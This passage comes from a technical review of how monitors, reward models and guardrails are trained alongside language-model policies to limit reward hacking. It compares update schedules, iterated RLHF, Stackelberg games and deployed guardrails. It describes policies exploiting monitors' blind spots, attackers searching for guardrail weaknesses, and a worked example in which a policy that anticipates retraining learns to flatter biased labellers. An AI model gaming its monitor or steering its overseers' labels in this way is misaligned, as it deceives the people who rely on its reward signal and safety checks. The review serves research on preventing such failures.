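Warm-up length varies widely. VARL's warm-up lasts 20 steps, while the discriminator in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trains for 250 steps before 400 steps of joint training. Hong and colleagues start from a reward model they have already trained on 58,700 labelled answers. Chi and colleagues warm up both sides for one pass through the data, during which the policy learns to copy GPT-5-Chat's replies directly.

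Chi and colleagues also tested the warm-up by removing it from one side at a time. The scores below are for their 7-billion-parameter policy on the main test, with another language model as judge.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 |
| Copying replies only | 49.2 |
| Joint training, no discriminator warm-up | 49.0 |
| Joint training, no policy warm-up | 49.7 |
| Joint training, both warmed up | 50.8 |

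When the discriminator had no warm-up, its feedback was too uninformative to help, and most of the gain disappeared. Chi and colleagues think that skipping the policy's warm-up made it too easy for the discriminator to distinguish the two sources. Skipping a warm-up can therefore leave the monitor too weak or too strong, depending on which model skips it.

They did not compare warm-ups of different lengths. It is reasonable to end the warm-up when the monitor's accuracy on held-out outputs stops improving. A longer warm-up cannot prepare the monitor for exploits that the starting policy doesn't yet use.

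### How often the monitor updates

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* updates the monitor, a discriminator, three times for every policy update. It argues that a single update would leave the discriminator undertrained and its rewards noisy and easy to hack. Damani and colleagues instead pause updates to their monitor to stop it from becoming too strong.

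Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, restrict the monitor's updates further. Their policy is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. It plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing what comes next. When trained only for harmony, it repeated a few safe chords. They therefore trained a discriminator to tell the policy's chord sequences from real ones, and gave the policy an added reward of −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence is real.

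For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updated once every five. After that, it updated only when the policy's average reward from the discriminator over the last three updates was above 1, which happened 27 times in the remaining 800 policy updates, about once in 30. The discriminator raised a measure of variety from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real music, and slightly improved harmony.

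These schedules differ less than their update counts do. Wu and colleagues' discriminator has a peak learning rate 180 times the policy's. By the cumulative measure from the first section, which multiplies the learning rate by the number of steps, it learned about 36 times as fast as the policy in the first phase and about 6 times as fast in the second, if both learning rates follow the same schedule. The discriminator in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has twice the policy's learning rate and three times as many updates, so its ratio is also 6. The networks are too different for the match to mean much, but the comparison shows that a monitor with few updates can still learn faster than the policy.

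The difficulty of the monitor's task probably explains more of the disagreement. In VARL and the music study, the labels record only where an output came from. The discriminator can use any difference in style to tell the sources apart, so it can get far ahead of the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* labels a policy's output as good if its final answer matches the expert's, so the policy's style appears in both good and bad examples. The discriminator then has to find errors in the reasoning, which is harder, so it is more likely to fall behind.

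None of these studies' main experiments compares different update ratios. The next table shows which parts of each schedule they did test.

| Study | Monitor updates | Part of the schedule tested |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | At most one per policy update, only below 80% accuracy | None |
| Wu and colleagues | One per five policy updates, then about one per 30 | None |
| Hong and colleagues | One per policy update | Updating against freezing |
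| Chi and colleagues | One per policy update | Warm-up; updating against freezing |
| *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Three per policy update | None |
| *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* | Five, then five for the policy, in turn | The update rule, but not the ratio |

The studies that don't report testing the schedule did test other choices, such as the monitor's input or the form of the reward. Their results show that the whole method worked, but not that it needed the gate or the extra updates.

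### Telling a lagging monitor from an overpowering one

A monitor that lags behind the policy needs more updates, and one that overpowers it needs fewer. Developers can tell these cases apart by measuring the monitor's average score, its accuracy, and the spread of its scores among outputs for the same prompt. They should take these measurements on the policy's newest outputs, before the monitor trains on them. Wu and colleagues, for example, logged accuracy as an average over eight gradient steps, so their figure is higher than the monitor's accuracy before those steps.

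The average score has a ceiling. Suppose a discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and current outputs, and let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities of an output y among the demonstrations and among the policy's outputs. The discriminator's best response is p/(p + q), as in a GAN, so its average score on the policy's outputs is

$$\sum_y q\,\frac{p}{p+q}=\frac12-\frac14\sum_y\frac{(p-q)^2}{p+q}\;\le\;\frac12.$$

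Damani and colleagues use this identity to justify their choice of reward, but it can also be used to test whether the discriminator is lagging behind the policy. If the average score on a large batch of new outputs is above ½, the discriminator can't be at its best response, however good the policy is. Mixing in old outputs raises this limit, to at most ⅔ if they make up half of the generated examples.

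For Wu and colleagues' reward, −ln(1 − D), the corresponding ceiling is ln 2, or about 0.69. Their threshold of 1 is higher, so the discriminator resumes training only once it is clearly behind the policy. Damani and colleagues' gate can open much earlier, because even a discriminator at its best response will be less than 80% accurate if the policy's outputs already resemble the demonstrations.

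For a monitor trained on labels of right and wrong, the reference point is the share of outputs that are acceptable, which its average score should equal if it is well calibrated. Hong and colleagues' frozen reward model gave an average score of nearly 1 to a policy that was solving about half of the test problems. The scores were for training problems, which were different, but a gap this large still suggests that the monitor had fallen behind the policy.

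The spread of the scores shows whether an accurate monitor is still useful for training. As with GANs, scores near zero barely differ even when the log-odds do. Two outputs with log-odds of −2 and −1 have scores 0.15 apart, but at −8 and −7 the gap is only 0.0006. The monitor rejects both outputs in each case, so its accuracy is the same. An accuracy gate would therefore pause its updates in both cases, although the monitor has overpowered the policy only in the second, where the scores are too close together to be useful for training.

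Rescaling rewards within each group of outputs can hide this problem by magnifying noise. A developer can check for noise by scoring the same outputs with the previous version of the monitor. If the two versions rank the outputs very differently, most of the spread in scores is probably noise.

| Average score | Accuracy | Spread | Likely state | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the ceiling | Low or falling | Any | Monitor lags | More monitor updates on recent outputs |
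| Far below the ceiling | High | Almost none, or mostly noise | Monitor overpowers the policy | Pause the monitor or warm up the policy |
| Below the ceiling | High | Clear and consistent | Neither | Leave the schedule alone |
| Near the ceiling | Near 50% | Small | Well matched, or the monitor is too weak | Measure true quality |

An outside measure matters most in the last row. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about its training curves, where accuracy near 50% is a good sign only if the policy is also solving more problems. For a safety classifier trained on labels, however, accuracy near 50% on a balanced test is a failure.

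These signs follow from the formulas, but nobody seems to have used them together to control a training run. They can also change during a run. For example, VARL's outbreak of hacking looks like a short period of lag in a run whose gate was meant to prevent the opposite problem.

Developers want the best possible detector after release, so pausing a safety monitor's training has a drawback that doesn't arise with a discriminator for style. They could pause only the copy that supplies the reward and keep training a second copy that has no influence on the policy. The second copy would also be a useful check on the first.

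Using a bigger monitor may not fix lag. When Chi and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion one and kept the policy at 3 billion, the score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. With a 7-billion policy, doubling the discriminator to 14 billion changed the score from 50.8 to 50.5. They conclude that the discriminator and policy should be evenly matched, though they didn't retune the schedule for the larger discriminators in this comparison.

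### Old outputs in the monitor's data

Damani and colleagues keep old outputs to prevent forgetting, and their even split ensures that at least half of the discriminator's generated examples are recent. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains its monitor half on correct reasoning steps and half on errors from current and past versions of its generator.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* stores the 50 most recent batches. If the discriminator samples evenly from them, the newest batch supplies 2% of its data, and the average example is about 25 policy updates old. Training on this old data could cause some of the lag that the extra updates are meant to fix. Sampling more new outputs would address the problem directly, while extra updates on old data would help only partly.

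None of the three studies reports a main experiment without its replay buffer, so the evidence that replay helps still comes mostly from GANs.

### The form of the reward

VARL multiplies the checker's result V by the discriminator's score D, which can make the average reward higher for honest attempts than for hacked ones even when the checker is flawed. Suppose the policy solves 20% of problems honestly, hacked attempts always pass the checker, and the discriminator gives honest attempts a score of 0.5 and hacked ones 0.05. If the reward is the sum V + D, the average is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for an honest attempt and 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 for a hacked one. If the reward is the product, the averages are 0.1 and 0.05.

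Damani and colleagues tested both the sum and the product. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, where small edits passed both the checker and the discriminator. On the arithmetic task, the product discouraged hacking much more than the sum did.

They also explain why the score is a better multiplier than its log-odds. At the discriminator's best response, the average log-odds of the policy's outputs are never above zero. With log-odds as the multiplier, a passing answer would therefore usually earn a negative reward and a failing one would earn zero, so the policy would learn to fail. The score avoids this because it always lies between 0 and 1. This limited range also reduces the noise in the policy's updates, but it makes the loss of spread described above more likely.

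*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses log-odds without a checker and clips them to a fixed range. In tests with a small model, accuracy varied between 52% and 58% across five ranges with no clear pattern, and was 58% without clipping. Clipping may matter so little because the method also divides rewards by their spread within each group.

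The number of rewards the discriminator gave per answer mattered far more. For one 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 85.8% with a single score at the end of each answer, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens, and 38.4% with a score for every token. Imitating the expert solutions directly gave 70.1%. Scoring every token gives the discriminator many more opportunities to make errors, which directly affect the policy's reward. The number of scores mattered much less for a newer 4-billion-parameter model, which achieved between 87.8% and 90.4% with all three approaches.

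A strong reward from the monitor can also reduce performance on the task. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on the discriminator's reward, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and variety didn't improve.

### What the monitor reads

The swings in story length described in the first section happened because VARL's discriminator read whole stories and relied on their length. Damani and colleagues fixed this by having another language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and giving the discriminator only the summary. Training became steadier and the policy's reward was higher. Using summaries probably helped more than changing the update schedule could have, because a faster discriminator would still have learned to use length.

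Wu and colleagues also got better results when they gave the monitor less input. Training with a discriminator that read both the melody and the chords gave a variety score of 23.5, compared with 26.6 for one that read only the chords. The harmony score was also lower with both inputs. They suspect that the extra input made it easier to memorise particular songs.

Changing a discriminator's labels can remove a shortcut without removing any input. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 3-billion-parameter policy reached 31% accuracy when the discriminator separated expert solutions from the policy's. Labelling solutions by whether their final answers matched the expert's raised accuracy to 56%. The correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 when the training data also included expert solutions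 with deliberate errors.

Each restriction on a safety monitor's input could cause it to miss something dangerous. A summary that hides the length of the original text would also omit a dangerous detail if the summariser treated it as minor. Developers could give the restricted version to the monitor that supplies the reward and use a separate monitor to check samples of the full text.

Fixed rules handle some violations better than a learned discriminator does. Wu and colleagues' reward included penalties for breaking the format, long silences and excessive repetition. When they removed all of these, the policy learned to produce invalid sequences that still earned reward, even though the discriminator was still learning. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences made the outputs valid again.

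### Updates that anticipate the other side

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* changes the update rule as well as the schedule. Its monitor judges single steps of mathematical reasoning. The policy's task is to turn a correct step into a wrong one that the monitor accepts, so it acts as an automated attacker, and the aim is to produce a better monitor. If z holds the settings of both sides and F(z) their combined gradient, the *optimistic* update with learning rate η is

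$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\bigl[2F(z_t)-F(z_{t-1})\bigr].$$

An ordinary update uses F(z_t) alone. The optimistic rule adds the latest change in the gradient, on the assumption that the change will continue. Each side therefore starts to slow down before it reaches the fixed point, rather than after overshooting it.

The undamped Dirac-GAN shows the effect. With simultaneous updates, equal speeds, a step size h and an interaction strength c, the optimistic rule multiplies the size of the swings at each step by

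$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4h^2c^2}}{2}}$$

as long as hc is below ½. With h = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the swings shrink to about 29% of their original size in 1,000 steps. Under the ordinary rule they grew 3.5-fold. The optimistic rule thus provides damping without a penalty on the monitor, and so without the permanent exploitation that such a penalty can cause.

The damping weakens as the steps get smaller. With h halved and twice as many steps, the swings shrink only to about 53%. Language models usually train at very low learning rates, so the rule may help less than this example suggests unless the monitor and the model interact strongly.

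The paper tested the rule by measuring how well the finished monitor guided another language model through mathematics problems. During training, the monitor and the language model trained with it both received a bonus for varied choices, which is another source of damping.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.2% |
| Without the variety bonus | 80.9% |
| Without optimistic updates | 79.2% |
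| Without either | 78.4% |

Removing both features lowered final accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, less than the 10.3-point sum of the losses from removing each one separately, as one would expect if their effects partly overlap. Because the comparison measures final accuracy, it doesn't show whether the two sides cycled more without these features.

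## Retraining a reward model between rounds of policy training

The methods in the last section updated the monitor every few steps. People cannot label outputs that quickly, so developers who rely on human judgements usually work in rounds. They train the policy against a fixed reward model, collect comparisons of its new outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat. This is called *iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback* (iterated RLHF).

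The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the ratio of learning rates matters less than how far the policy moves before developers retrain the reward model. For each round, developers choose how long to train each model, whether to keep comparisons from earlier rounds, and whether to continue training the previous round's policy or restart from the original.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

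In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of reusing data, reward models and policies, but kept every round the same length. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward models 70 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers, and its scores served as the measure of true quality. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new reward model on these comparisons, starting from the same initial weights each time, and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration.

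The *KL divergence* measures how far a policy's output probabilities have moved from the original policy's. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original each time kept positive scores even at high divergence. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. In every round, the distributions of the two models' scores also moved apart again once the policy had drifted far enough, which the average scores did not show.

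Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, pooling gave the reward model about 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. When Wolf and colleagues drew a fixed number of comparisons from all the rounds, the result was only slightly better than using the newest ones alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore probably came from having more data, not from including older outputs.

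Combining old reward models was less useful than pooling the data. At 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or weights was not clearly better than using the latest model alone. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

The strongest evidence for restarting the policy each round is that policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted improved every round with the same data sampling method. Continued training had made the outputs less varied, which limited further learning. The drift penalty also measured distance from the policy at the start of the current round, so the total drift could grow from round to round. Starting partway between the previous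 round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

Restarting discards the policy's earlier training, which limits how much the policy can gain over several rounds. But the developer keeps the labelled comparisons, which contain what people have learned about the policy's exploits. For a safety monitor, that seems a good reason to restart by default, at least when the developer can afford it.

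### Why the rounds may not settle

A reward model is *performatively stable* if training a policy against it, and then retraining it on that policy's outputs, gives the same reward model back. The theory of performative prediction gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches such a point. The reward model's loss must be smooth, with some constant b, and curve upwards everywhere by at least m. A change of size δ in the reward model must also shift the distribution of the policy's outputs by at most εδ. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable reward model by at most

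$$\frac{\varepsilon b}{m},$$

so the rounds converge if this factor is below 1.

Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks the condition on ε, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. Their drift penalty had a weight β of 0.0001. For a policy trained to its optimum, raising one answer's score by Δ multiplies its odds against another answer by e^(Δ/β), so a change of 0.001 would multiply the odds by about 22,000, compared with 1.1 if β were 0.01. Stopping each round early keeps the policy away from this optimum, so shorter rounds should act as damping, although the experiments did not test this.

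Even if retraining converged, the policy could still behave badly. In the first section's one-dimensional example, the final reward model is performatively stable, but the policy's output is far from the best one.

### The gradient through the next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues attribute failures like this one to a missing part of the policy's gradient. They apply the total gradient from the section on speed ratios, with the policy as leader and the reward model as follower. The total gradient is the ordinary policy gradient plus the missing part, which they call *parameter steering*. It accounts for how the policy's outputs will change the reward model at its next retraining.

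They prove that the second part acts like an addition to the reward for each output y. If s(y) is the reward model's score, the *effective reward* is

$$\tilde s(y)=s(y)+\bar g\cdot I(y).$$

I(y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if y had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector ḡ is the direction that most increases the policy's average score. An output therefore gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise that average, and a penalty if it would lower it.

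Calculating I(y) exactly requires inverting a very large matrix, so Gauthier and colleagues consider only how training on an output would change that output's own score. If the reward model learns by reducing its squared error, the addition becomes

$$-\bigl(s(y)-U(y)\bigr)\,\|\nabla s(y)\|^2,$$

where U(y) is the output's true value and ∇s(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. Overestimated outputs receive a penalty and underestimated ones a bonus.

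Ordinary training leaves this term out, so the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy may have moved to other outputs that the reward model has not yet been trained on. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*. Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds the term to the reward.

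The remedy works well in the one-dimensional example. After full retraining, the reward model's score for the policy's output equals the output's true value U(r). A policy that accounts for this maximises U(r) − r²/2, where the second term penalises large outputs. It settles at r = 0.89, where the output is worth 3.95 instead of 2.67.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested a small neural network as the reward model, in a setting with a ten-dimensional output whose true value had a single peak. Under ordinary training, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. The drift was particularly severe when the reward model had two layers of 32 units, too few to represent the peak well. It largely disappeared with 256 units per layer.

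Keeping all the old data also helped the small network and let the policy approach the peak. But keeping only the latest 500 outputs did not reliably prevent collapse. The policy contributed five outputs per iteration, so this buffer covered only the last 100 of 4,000 iterations.

The theory assumes that the reward model's loss curves upwards in every direction, which guarantees a single best response. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during a run, and it was false at all of them. Their approximation still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions).

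### A test with a language model

In the language-model experiment, the policy was Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, it wrote eight candidate replies, then learned to imitate the one with the highest score. The reward model was a pretrained network with only its last layer trainable. A frozen copy of Llama was the oracle that supplied the reward model's preference labels.

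Gauthier and colleagues compared ordinary training with two versions of their correction. The first calculated the reward model's errors from the oracle's preferences, while the second estimated them from how the reward model's scores had changed at its latest update. If an output's score is falling, the reward model has probably been overestimating it. In its simplest form, the second version adds a multiple of the latest change to the current score, much like the optimistic updates in the previous section. Its estimates had the right sign in 92.7% of the cases checked.

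The trained policies then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and another language model compared their answers.

| Correction, compared with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using oracle labels | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Without oracle labels | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

"Without oracle labels" describes only the correction, because the reward model learned from the oracle in every run. The first version used oracle labels for all eight candidates, whereas ordinary training used a label only for the chosen one, so part of its advantage may come from the extra labels.

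The second version is a fairer test, and its advantage is small. With ties included in the total, it won 29.6% of the comparisons and lost 24.6%. Each method had only one training run, so the result could depend on the random seed.

The oracle preferred replies to which the frozen Llama model assigned higher probability, so it did not judge truthfulness either. The experiment therefore tested whether a correction based on that preference also improved truthfulness. In some of the published examples, the version with oracle labels avoided a false answer by declining to answer.

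### Why both studies can be right

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduces overoptimisation, while Gauthier and colleagues found that a policy can collapse despite constant retraining. Both findings can be true, partly because Gauthier and colleagues compared ordinary retraining with their correction, not with a frozen reward model. Retraining could help a great deal and still not prevent the collapse they describe.

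The set-ups also differ in ways that both studies found important. Wolf and colleagues' best method pooled all the data and restarted the policy every round. In the experiments where Gauthier and colleagues saw collapse, the reward model had little capacity or a short memory, and the policy never restarted. Their runs with a larger network or a full history came much closer to Wolf and colleagues' results. Wolf and colleagues' policies that never restarted failed to recover. This looks rather like collapse, but nobody has tested whether the missing gradient caused it.

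A developer should probably try a larger reward model, pooled data and restarts before using a foresighted correction. These measures are simpler and don't require an estimate of how the reward model will change.

### Whether a policy that anticipates retraining is safer

Gauthier and colleagues' correction relies on labels that lower the scores of bad outputs. If the labellers themselves overrate some outputs, anticipation can make the policy worse.

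Suppose a policy gives honest answers worth 2 and flattering answers worth 1, and a share p of its answers are flattering. The reward model cannot distinguish the two kinds, so after retraining it gives both the same score, which is the average label. In the next table, the labellers either rate every answer correctly or give flattering answers a 3 instead of a 1. The effective rewards come from the exact formula.

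| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 1 |
| Score with correct labels | 2 − p | 2 − p |
| Effective reward with correct labels | 2 | 1 |
| Score with biased labels | 2 + p | 2 + p |
| Effective reward with biased labels | 2 | 3 |

An ordinary policy has no incentive to change p in either case, because the reward model gives both kinds of answer the same score. An anticipating policy stops flattering if the labels are correct. If they are biased, it flatters in every answer, because each flattering answer raises the next reward model's scores for all its answers. The labellers' bias doesn't affect the ordinary policy because the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of answer.

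The effective reward here is the label. More generally, if a reward model has a freely adjustable constant and is fitted by least squares without shrinkage, its average score on the policy's outputs equals their average label. A policy that fully anticipates retraining therefore maximises the average label, minus any penalty for drift. This gives it a direct incentive to exploit the labellers' errors, but no incentive to exploit the reward model's errors.

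Dropping the bonuses but keeping the penalties would not solve this. With biased labels, honest answers would receive 2 and flattering ones 2 + p, so flattery would still score higher once any was present.

Gauthier and colleagues recognise a version of the risk. They write that if a policy can steer its reward model towards overestimating answers that tell people what they want to hear, giving such answers is an optimal strategy. Their experiments treat the labels as the truth, so they do not test this risk. A developer who uses the correction should therefore have careful reviewers recheck the outputs that receive the largest bonuses.

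Methods that generate labels automatically need even more care. *Mutual-Taught* (2025) alternates between improving a policy with a reward model and retraining the reward model. The retraining uses no new human labels and instead treats the policy's outputs after an update as better than its outputs before. This keeps the reward model's data current, but if the update taught the policy an exploit, the new labels mark the exploit as better. An anticipating policy would have an especially bad incentive here, because almost any change in its outputs would count as an improvement. Such a method needs a quality check that doesn't depend on either model.

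### Stackelberg games between two policies

Some recent methods use the leader and follower roles without retraining a monitor. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the leader is a policy that answers a prompt, and the follower is a second policy that sees the answer and tries to improve it. A fixed preference model picks the better of the two answers, so the leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on.

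Both policies share one network, so Pásztor and colleagues make the follower learn faster by giving its part of the loss more weight. For a model with 500 million parameters, they measured how often the preference model rated each policy's answers better than the original model's.

| Weight on the follower | Leader preferred | Follower preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 80.6% |
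| 10 | 71.0% | 78.3% |

Making the follower faster improved its own answers only up to a point, while the leader's answers kept getting worse. With a model three times as large, a weight of 1 gave the highest scores, around 85% for both sides. But the policy had learned to answer every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details, so the game had not removed the incentive to exploit a fixed monitor.

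Pásztor and colleagues guarantee convergence for the average of all the settings reached during training, but not for the final policies, which a developer would normally release. The guarantee also requires that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every answer directly.

A successor, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026), does guarantee this for the final policies in a regularised game. It uses a different update rule and penalises each side for drifting from its starting policy. After t steps, a side's distance from the equilibrium is at most a constant times (1 − ηw)^t, where η is its learning rate and w is the weight on its penalty. The proof requires ηw to be larger for the follower than for the leader, and at most 1. With ηw = 0.01 for the leader, the bound on its distance halves about every 69 steps.

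This result has limited relevance to monitors. The follower sees each answer before it replies, so its best reply does not depend on how often the leader gives that answer. The follower's target therefore never moves, and K is zero in the bound on tracking error from the first section. A reward model that learns from the policy's outputs has a moving target, so the same argument does not apply to it.

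The proof also doesn't cover neural networks. Formenti and colleagues found that training with language models was often unstable and that the usual gradual increase in learning rates did not help, so they also gradually raised the ratio of the follower's learning rate to the leader's from 1 to its final value.

Their game has a different purpose from Pásztor and colleagues'. The follower is trained to find answers that make five frozen preference models disagree about which answer is better, and the leader is trained to prevent disagreement. Comparisons with high disagreement are candidates for human labelling. Training raised the share of comparisons above a fixed disagreement threshold from 10.0% to 33.7%. The share both above the threshold and wrong, according to a simulated labeller, rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

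This helps a developer who wants more errors from a fixed number of generated comparisons, but labels are usually scarcer. Of the trained pair's comparisons above the threshold, 29.7% were errors. The published figures imply about 44% for the untrained pair, so each label would have revealed more errors without the game. The game could still be worthwhile because the trained pair may find different errors. Formenti and colleagues leave retraining the preference models on these comparisons to future work, so it's not yet clear whether retraining would make the models harder to exploit.

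### Adding penalties during a round

A developer can also change the monitor during a round without retraining the reward model. Baldo and colleagues do this with Dynalize, described in the first section, which uses a language model to write penalties for the policy's bad habits. A smaller language model checks every output against the current list of penalties. Each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward, and the rest of the reward still comes from the reward model.

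The next table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. The scores come from outside benchmarks, one for counselling and one for creative writing.

| Task and method | Best score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

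Dynalize reached higher peaks and declined less afterwards, even though its reward-model scores were lower late in training. Baldo and colleagues also checked the final counselling policies against all the penalties found during the run. Without Dynalize, more than 90% of replies matched at least one penalty, and the average reply matched more than four, compared with fewer than two with Dynalize. In creative writing without penalties, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

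It is important to find habits early because the policy learns only from differences between replies to the same prompt. Baldo and colleagues generate 16 replies per prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each reply's reward. If all 16 have the same habit, the penalty cancels out. If one reply avoids the habit, that reply gains 0.47 relative to the average, while each of the others loses only 0.03. A penalty introduced after a habit has become nearly universal therefore has no effect until the policy produces a reply without the habit.

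Dynalize can also drop a penalty too early, because it removes any penalty that none of the sampled outputs trigger. This keeps the list short, but the policy can then return to the old habit without being penalized until the language model detects it again. A GAN's generator can return to an old kind of output for the same reason. Keeping retired penalties and testing them occasionally would be an easy precaution.

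Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found. The policy still found ways to exploit the retrained model, and adding Dynalize again gave better results than using that model alone.

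## Updating a monitor after deployment

During training, a developer can retrain the monitor within minutes and discard a bad run. A released monitor, which developers often call a *guardrail*, usually screens users' requests to a model and the model's replies. Users, customers and reviewers report its mistakes, often days later, so developers update it in batches. The policy may stay frozen for months while its users learn which wordings get through and attackers search for weaknesses.

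A monitor's errors also affect people, since a missed request may lead to harm and a false alarm blocks someone who did nothing wrong. False alarms can easily outnumber correct ones because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a guardrail that catches 99% of them and blocks 1.5% of the harmless ones will stop 99 harmful requests and about 1,500 harmless ones.

### Whether the monitor should train the policy

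The most important choice is whether to train the policy on the monitor's output. Without that training, the policy has no way to learn the monitor's blind spots. If developers train the next version of the model on what the monitor flagged, they restore the feedback from monitor to policy, with a delay of months. A low alarm rate on the new version is then weak evidence that it is safe, because training selected for a low alarm rate.

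Developers should keep at least one monitor for evaluation only, and never use its scores in the reward or to select training examples. Ideally, they should not use the scores to choose between checkpoints either, since picking the best of 50 by a monitor's score is a mild form of training on it. The evaluation monitor should also have different training data and a different base model from the monitors used in training, because monitors built in the same way are likely to miss the same things. When it finds a problem, developers can collect new labelled examples of that problem rather than add the monitor to the reward. The monitor still becomes less independent as they fix what it finds, so they will need to replace it from time to time.

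Few studies test this arrangement directly, but some research on safety training is relevant. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to handle harmful requests while a second model learned to attack it. A fixed third model judged the replies in pairs. When the judge scored replies individually instead, the rewards logged during training looked better, but attacks succeeded more often in separate tests (14.1% of the time instead of 4.7% on one test, and 30.8% instead of 8.5% on another). A developer who had only the training curves would have preferred the worse model, although the curves were not comparable because they came from different forms of the judge.

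Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, looked for reward hacking by training one model with the safety classifier WildGuard and another with a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard. They then tested both models on the same attacks, using WildGuard to score the results. The attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time before training, 17.9% after training with WildGuard and 15.6% after training with Qwen3Guard. The model that had never trained against WildGuard did slightly better, which is reassuring, although it can't rule out mistakes that both classifiers make.

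In a third study, the measured rate of harmful replies depended heavily on the judge. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, trained their model with Qwen3Guard. On plain harmful requests, the rate fell from 25.0% to 1.9% with Qwen3Guard as the judge, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% with GPT-4o. The gap after training probably comes mostly from differences between the judges or the test procedures, rather than from the model learning to exploit Qwen3Guard. Liu and colleagues' model, trained with WildGuard, had nearly the same gap in these tests, with 4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o. Even so, anyone relying on Qwen3Guard alone would have been far too confident about both models.

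### How far a monitor falls behind

The numbers in the next three calculations are invented for illustration. Let a monitor's *recall* be the share of harmful cases it catches, and suppose that recall falls by r = 0.4 percentage points for each day since the monitor's newest training data. The team retrains every T = 14 days, and labels take D = 5 days to arrive. A new version's data is already 5 days old when it goes live, and 19 days old when the next version replaces it. The loss of recall is therefore

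$$r\left(D+\tfrac{T}{2}\right)=4.8\ \text{points on average},\qquad r\,(D+T)=7.6\ \text{points at its peak}.$$

| Retraining interval | Label delay | Average loss | Peak loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 4.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 7 days | 5 days | 3.4 points | 4.8 points |
| 1 day | 5 days | 2.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 14 days | 1 day | 3.2 points | 6.0 points |
| 7 days | 1 day | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |

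Frequent retraining can't bring the average loss below rD, which is 2 points with a 5-day delay. Weekly retraining with fast labels loses less on average than daily retraining with slow ones. (The decline plays the same part as the moving target in the tracking error under constant learning rates.)

Real declines are rarely this smooth, because a new attack may get past a monitor completely on its first day. In that case, the same formula gives the time until a fix goes live, which averages 12 days and is 19 at worst.

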